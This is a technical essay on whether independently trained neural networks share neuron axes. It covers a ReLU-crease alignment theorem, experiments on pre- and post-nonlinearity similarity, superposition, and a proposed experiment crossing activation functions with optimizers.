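Let $z_\ell^A(x)$ be the pre-activations of network $A$ in layer $\ell$ for input $x$, and $z_\ell^B(x)$ those of network $B$. The theorem uses these definitions:

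- **Weak alignment** means that an affine map $E_\ell(z) = Tz+a$ turns $A$'s pre-activations into $B$'s for every input in the task. The map must be injective, meaning that it never sends two different vectors to the same one. It can rotate and mix the coordinates freely.
- **Strong alignment** means that this map only reorders and rescales the coordinates, so that $(E_\ell z)_{\pi(j)} = \alpha_j z_j$ for some non-zero $\alpha_j$.
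- A ReLU neuron's axis is **used** if the task's inputs put its pre-activation on both sides of zero and the next layer gives its output a non-zero weight. Different neurons must also cross zero in different places.

The theorem states that if the networks are weakly aligned in layers $\ell$ and $\ell+1$, each used axis of $A$ in layer $\ell$ matches a different axis of $B$.

The proof relies on the kink in ReLU. The step from one layer's pre-activations to the next is $\Phi^A(z) = W\,\text{ReLU}(z)+b$. A small change in $z_j$ has no effect on the result when $z_j$ is negative, but changes it in proportion to $w_j$, the $j$th column of $W$, when $z_j$ is positive. The slope therefore jumps by $w_j$ at $z_j=0$, leaving a crease in the function.

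Applying an injective affine map with matrix $T'$ afterwards can't remove this crease, because it turns the non-zero jump $w_j$ into $T'w_j$, which is also non-zero. The map also can't create a new crease, because its slope is the same everywhere.

Now consider two ways to get from $A$'s layer $\ell$ to $B$'s layer $\ell+1$. We can apply $A$'s layer and then translate, or translate first and then apply $B$'s layer. Weak alignment in both layers means that the results are equal:

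$$E_{\ell+1}\big(\Phi^A(z)\big) = \Phi^B\big(E_\ell(z)\big).$$

The left-hand side has creases where some $z_j=0$, and the right-hand side has them where some $(E_\ell z)_i=0$. Since both sides are the same function, they have the same creases. Two affine functions that are zero on the same hyperplane are multiples of each other, so each used coordinate of $A$ is a multiple of one coordinate of $B$.

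For example, suppose $B$'s two pre-activations are $A$'s after a 45-degree rotation. In $A$'s coordinates, $A$'s creases lie along the axes and $B$'s lie along the diagonals. The two layers are weakly aligned before the ReLU, but no affine map can align them in the next layer. Without an activation function, there would be no creases, and an affine map could still align the layers.

Yamins and Nayebi prove a similar result for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, using softplus's curvature in place of ReLU's kink. For ReLU, $\alpha_j$ can be negative because a crease shows where a neuron switches on but not which side it is active on. Two neurons can therefore match under the theorem even if one is active exactly when the other is silent.

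The theorem also guarantees that at least a fraction $m_\ell(\varepsilon)/d_\ell$ of the axes match, where $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of used axes with which a network of this design can bring the loss down to $\varepsilon$, and $d_\ell$ is the number of neurons in $A$'s layer. In a layer of 512 neurons, the guarantee covers 78 per cent of them if the task needs 400, but less than 10 per cent if it needs only 50.

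### From the output back to earlier layers

The theorem takes weak alignment in two neighbouring layers as given. Yamins and Nayebi therefore add a second result that starts from weak alignment in a single late layer and works backwards. They write that layer as

$$b+\sum_j v_j\,\varphi\big(g_j(x)\big),$$

where $\varphi$ is the activation function and $g_j(x)$ is the pre-activation of neuron $j$ one layer earlier. If there is essentially only one way to write a function as such a sum, two networks that compute the same function must have the same $g_j$. Their neurons then match in the earlier layer, and the argument can be repeated from there.

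This requires each layer to be minimal, which roughly means that its neurons compute distinct functions and none is redundant. Some minimal networks are still exceptions, but they occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. However, training doesn't sample weights uniformly from that space, and Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that they haven't yet established that training produces minimal networks or avoids the exceptions.

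Real networks also agree only approximately, and errors can grow on the way back. The approximate version guarantees that the share of axes matching with accuracy $\theta$ in layer $r$ is at least

$$1-\frac{e_s^2\prod_\ell L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2\,d_r},$$

where $e_s$ is the mismatch in the final layer compared and $L_\ell$ limits how much the error can grow at each step. Suppose that the error can double at each of five steps, the layer has 512 neurons, and we require an accuracy of 0.9. The bound is then $1-200\,e_s^2$, so guaranteeing that even half the axes match requires a mismatch of at most 0.05. These numbers are only illustrative, because the paper doesn't calculate the constants for any real network.

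In transformers, the argument applies to MLP neurons and to attention heads, though heads match only as whole units because their internal coordinates are arbitrary. It doesn't apply to the coordinates of the residual stream, which, under the theory, should be only weakly aligned. Yamins and Nayebi use this to explain why Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, who tested the residual stream, found no privileged axes in vision transformers. For the same reason, the theory can't account for the small advantage of the original axes in Pythia's residual stream.

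### What measurements before and after the nonlinearity show

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, provide the main experimental support. They trained copies of an AlexNet-like image network from different seeds, using softplus followed by random noise as the activation function. They recorded the networks' responses to 10,000 images and tested how well one network's responses predicted another's on held-out images.

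Before the nonlinearity, a linear map predicted the other network's responses well in every layer. After it, the predictions were noticeably worse, especially in the middle layers. The networks became more alike again at the next layer's pre-activations. Thobani and colleagues call this repeated divergence and convergence "zippering".

The high similarity before the nonlinearity supports the theory's assumption of weak alignment in neighbouring layers, but the drop afterwards counts against its conclusion. If the neurons matched one to one, $z^B$ would be a reordered copy of $z^A$. Softplus acts on each coordinate separately, so the outputs would be reordered copies too, and a linear map would predict them just as well as before.

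The added noise can't fully explain the drop. When Thobani and colleagues undid the softplus, applied a linear map and then reapplied the softplus, they predicted the same outputs substantially better. A seven-layer network trained to make the prediction did hardly any better. The linear map must therefore have mixed coordinates in a way the softplus did not preserve. Soft matching, which pairs individual neurons, gave the worst predictions of all the methods.

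Yamins and Nayebi interpret the drop as evidence that the nonlinearities are useful. That may be true, but useful nonlinearities would not produce a drop if the axes matched. The data fit partial alignment better, and Thobani and colleagues themselves suggest that the best map between networks may be more flexible than one-to-one matching but more restricted than an arbitrary linear map.

### Spare neurons and superposition

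Two layers with many neurons can agree closely and still have completely different axes. For example, a layer of ReLU neurons can approximate $t^2$ for $t$ between 0 and 1 using 100 straight segments of equal width, each joining two points on the curve, with an error of at most 0.000025. A second network can put its joints halfway between those of the first. The two outputs then never differ by more than 0.000025, even though none of the joints coincide.

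All the neurons in this example are used, and the layers align exactly before the ReLU because every pre-activation is an affine function of $t$. Only the next layer's agreement is slightly inexact. If an error of 0.0025 is acceptable, ten segments are enough. Ten segments need nine creases, so even if the agreement were exact, the theorem would guarantee a match for at most 9 of the first network's 99 neurons.

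Yamins and Nayebi argue that large networks don't necessarily have many spare neurons. Whether a layer has spare neurons depends on how its width compares with the number of axes the task needs, not on the total number of weights. They also point out that language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful. But extra neurons can reduce the loss without each having a uniquely determined role, as the segments of the parabola show. Yamins and Nayebi suggest estimating how many axes a task needs by removing neurons or retraining with narrower layers.

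The two narrow toy networks, with 32 neurons for 64 features, had little room for spare neurons and represented nearly all the features, but their neurons still didn't match. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the networks reproduced their inputs only approximately, but it shows that limited capacity alone doesn't make neurons converge.

Superposition can also undermine weak alignment. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) considers networks that compress the same features with different matrices. If two networks each compress 1,000 independent features into 100 neurons using independent random weights, each keeps a random 100-dimensional part of the feature space, so a linear map from one can explain only about a tenth of the variance in the other. Yet both networks can retain enough information to recover all the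 features if few are active at once.

Independent random weights are the worst case, so Liu and colleagues also trained pairs of networks to compress the same sparse features so that a decoder could recover them. The similarity of their activations still fell as compression increased, while the decoded features remained almost perfectly aligned until compression became too severe. The theorem doesn't apply to layers like these, since they aren't weakly aligned. The image networks that Thobani and colleagues studied were evidently much closer to weak alignment, so the problem is probably more serious in some networks than in others.

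### How much a match should change our beliefs

Suppose we start out 50 per cent confident that an elementwise activation function caused training to place features on the neurons of a certain layer. How much a result should change this depends on how likely it would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. The probabilities in this table are invented:

| Result | Probability if true | Probability if false | New confidence |
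|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons match better than with shuffled inputs | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| Neurons match better than after a rotation | 0.70 | 0.50 | 58% |
| Neurons match no better than after a rotation | 0.30 | 0.50 | 38% |
| The original axes lose their advantage when a radial function replaces the elementwise one | 0.60 | 0.10 | 86% |

For the second row, the calculation is $0.70/(0.70+0.50)\approx0.58$. The rotated control helps only a little, because shared weights, the optimizer and the skewed outputs of ReLU can also give the original axes an advantage. If we thought these other causes produced a match only 10 per cent of the time, the same result would raise our confidence to 88 per cent. Ruling out other causes can matter more than measuring the match more precisely.

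### An experiment that separates the causes

A more informative experiment would vary the activation function and the optimizer independently. Half the networks would have an elementwise activation function and half a radial one. Within each half, some would train with Adam and others with a rotation-equivariant optimizer. The outcome is the advantage of the original axes over rotated ones when we match neurons between seeds. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

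| Explanation | Elementwise, Adam | Elementwise, equivariant | Radial, Adam | Radial, equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the activation function matters | advantage | advantage | none | none |
| Only Adam matters | advantage | none | advantage | none |
| Either is enough | advantage | advantage | advantage | none |
| Both are necessary | advantage | none | none | none |
| Runs inherit axes from another source | advantage | advantage | advantage | advantage |
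| Runs place different features on their neurons | none | none | none | none |

The last column is a check on the experiment. If the initial weights are Gaussian and nothing else singles out an axis, rotating a hidden layer's initial weights gives an equally likely training run with rotated activations, so the original axes can't have an advantage on average. If the results show such an advantage, the researcher has missed another source of shared axes, such as batch normalisation or frozen weights.

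If none of the four groups showed an advantage, the neurons could still be meaningful, because features could lie on individual neurons within each network.

All four groups should be trained to the same loss, because the match can change during training. The elementwise groups also need an untrained baseline or measurements before the nonlinearity, since ReLU outputs can favour the original axes even without training. Scalar-Adam would be a useful equivariant optimizer because it keeps an adaptive step size, although it uses the same one for every weight. Ten networks form 45 pairs, but these are not independent results, because each network appears in nine of them.

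Researchers have already run parts of this experiment. Brown and colleagues compared seeds in networks with elementwise activation functions trained with SGD, which is rotation-equivariant, but they did not include a rotated control. Khosla and Williams included one, also for networks with elementwise activation functions. For the radial groups, Bird has trained suitable autoencoders, but his published results concern how activations cluster within a network, not whether neurons match across seeds. Combining these studies can't replace the full experiment, because they also differ in architecture, task and measurement. Small fully connected networks would be a practical place to start, because they can work without batch normalisation and skip paths, and training them from many seeds takes little compute.
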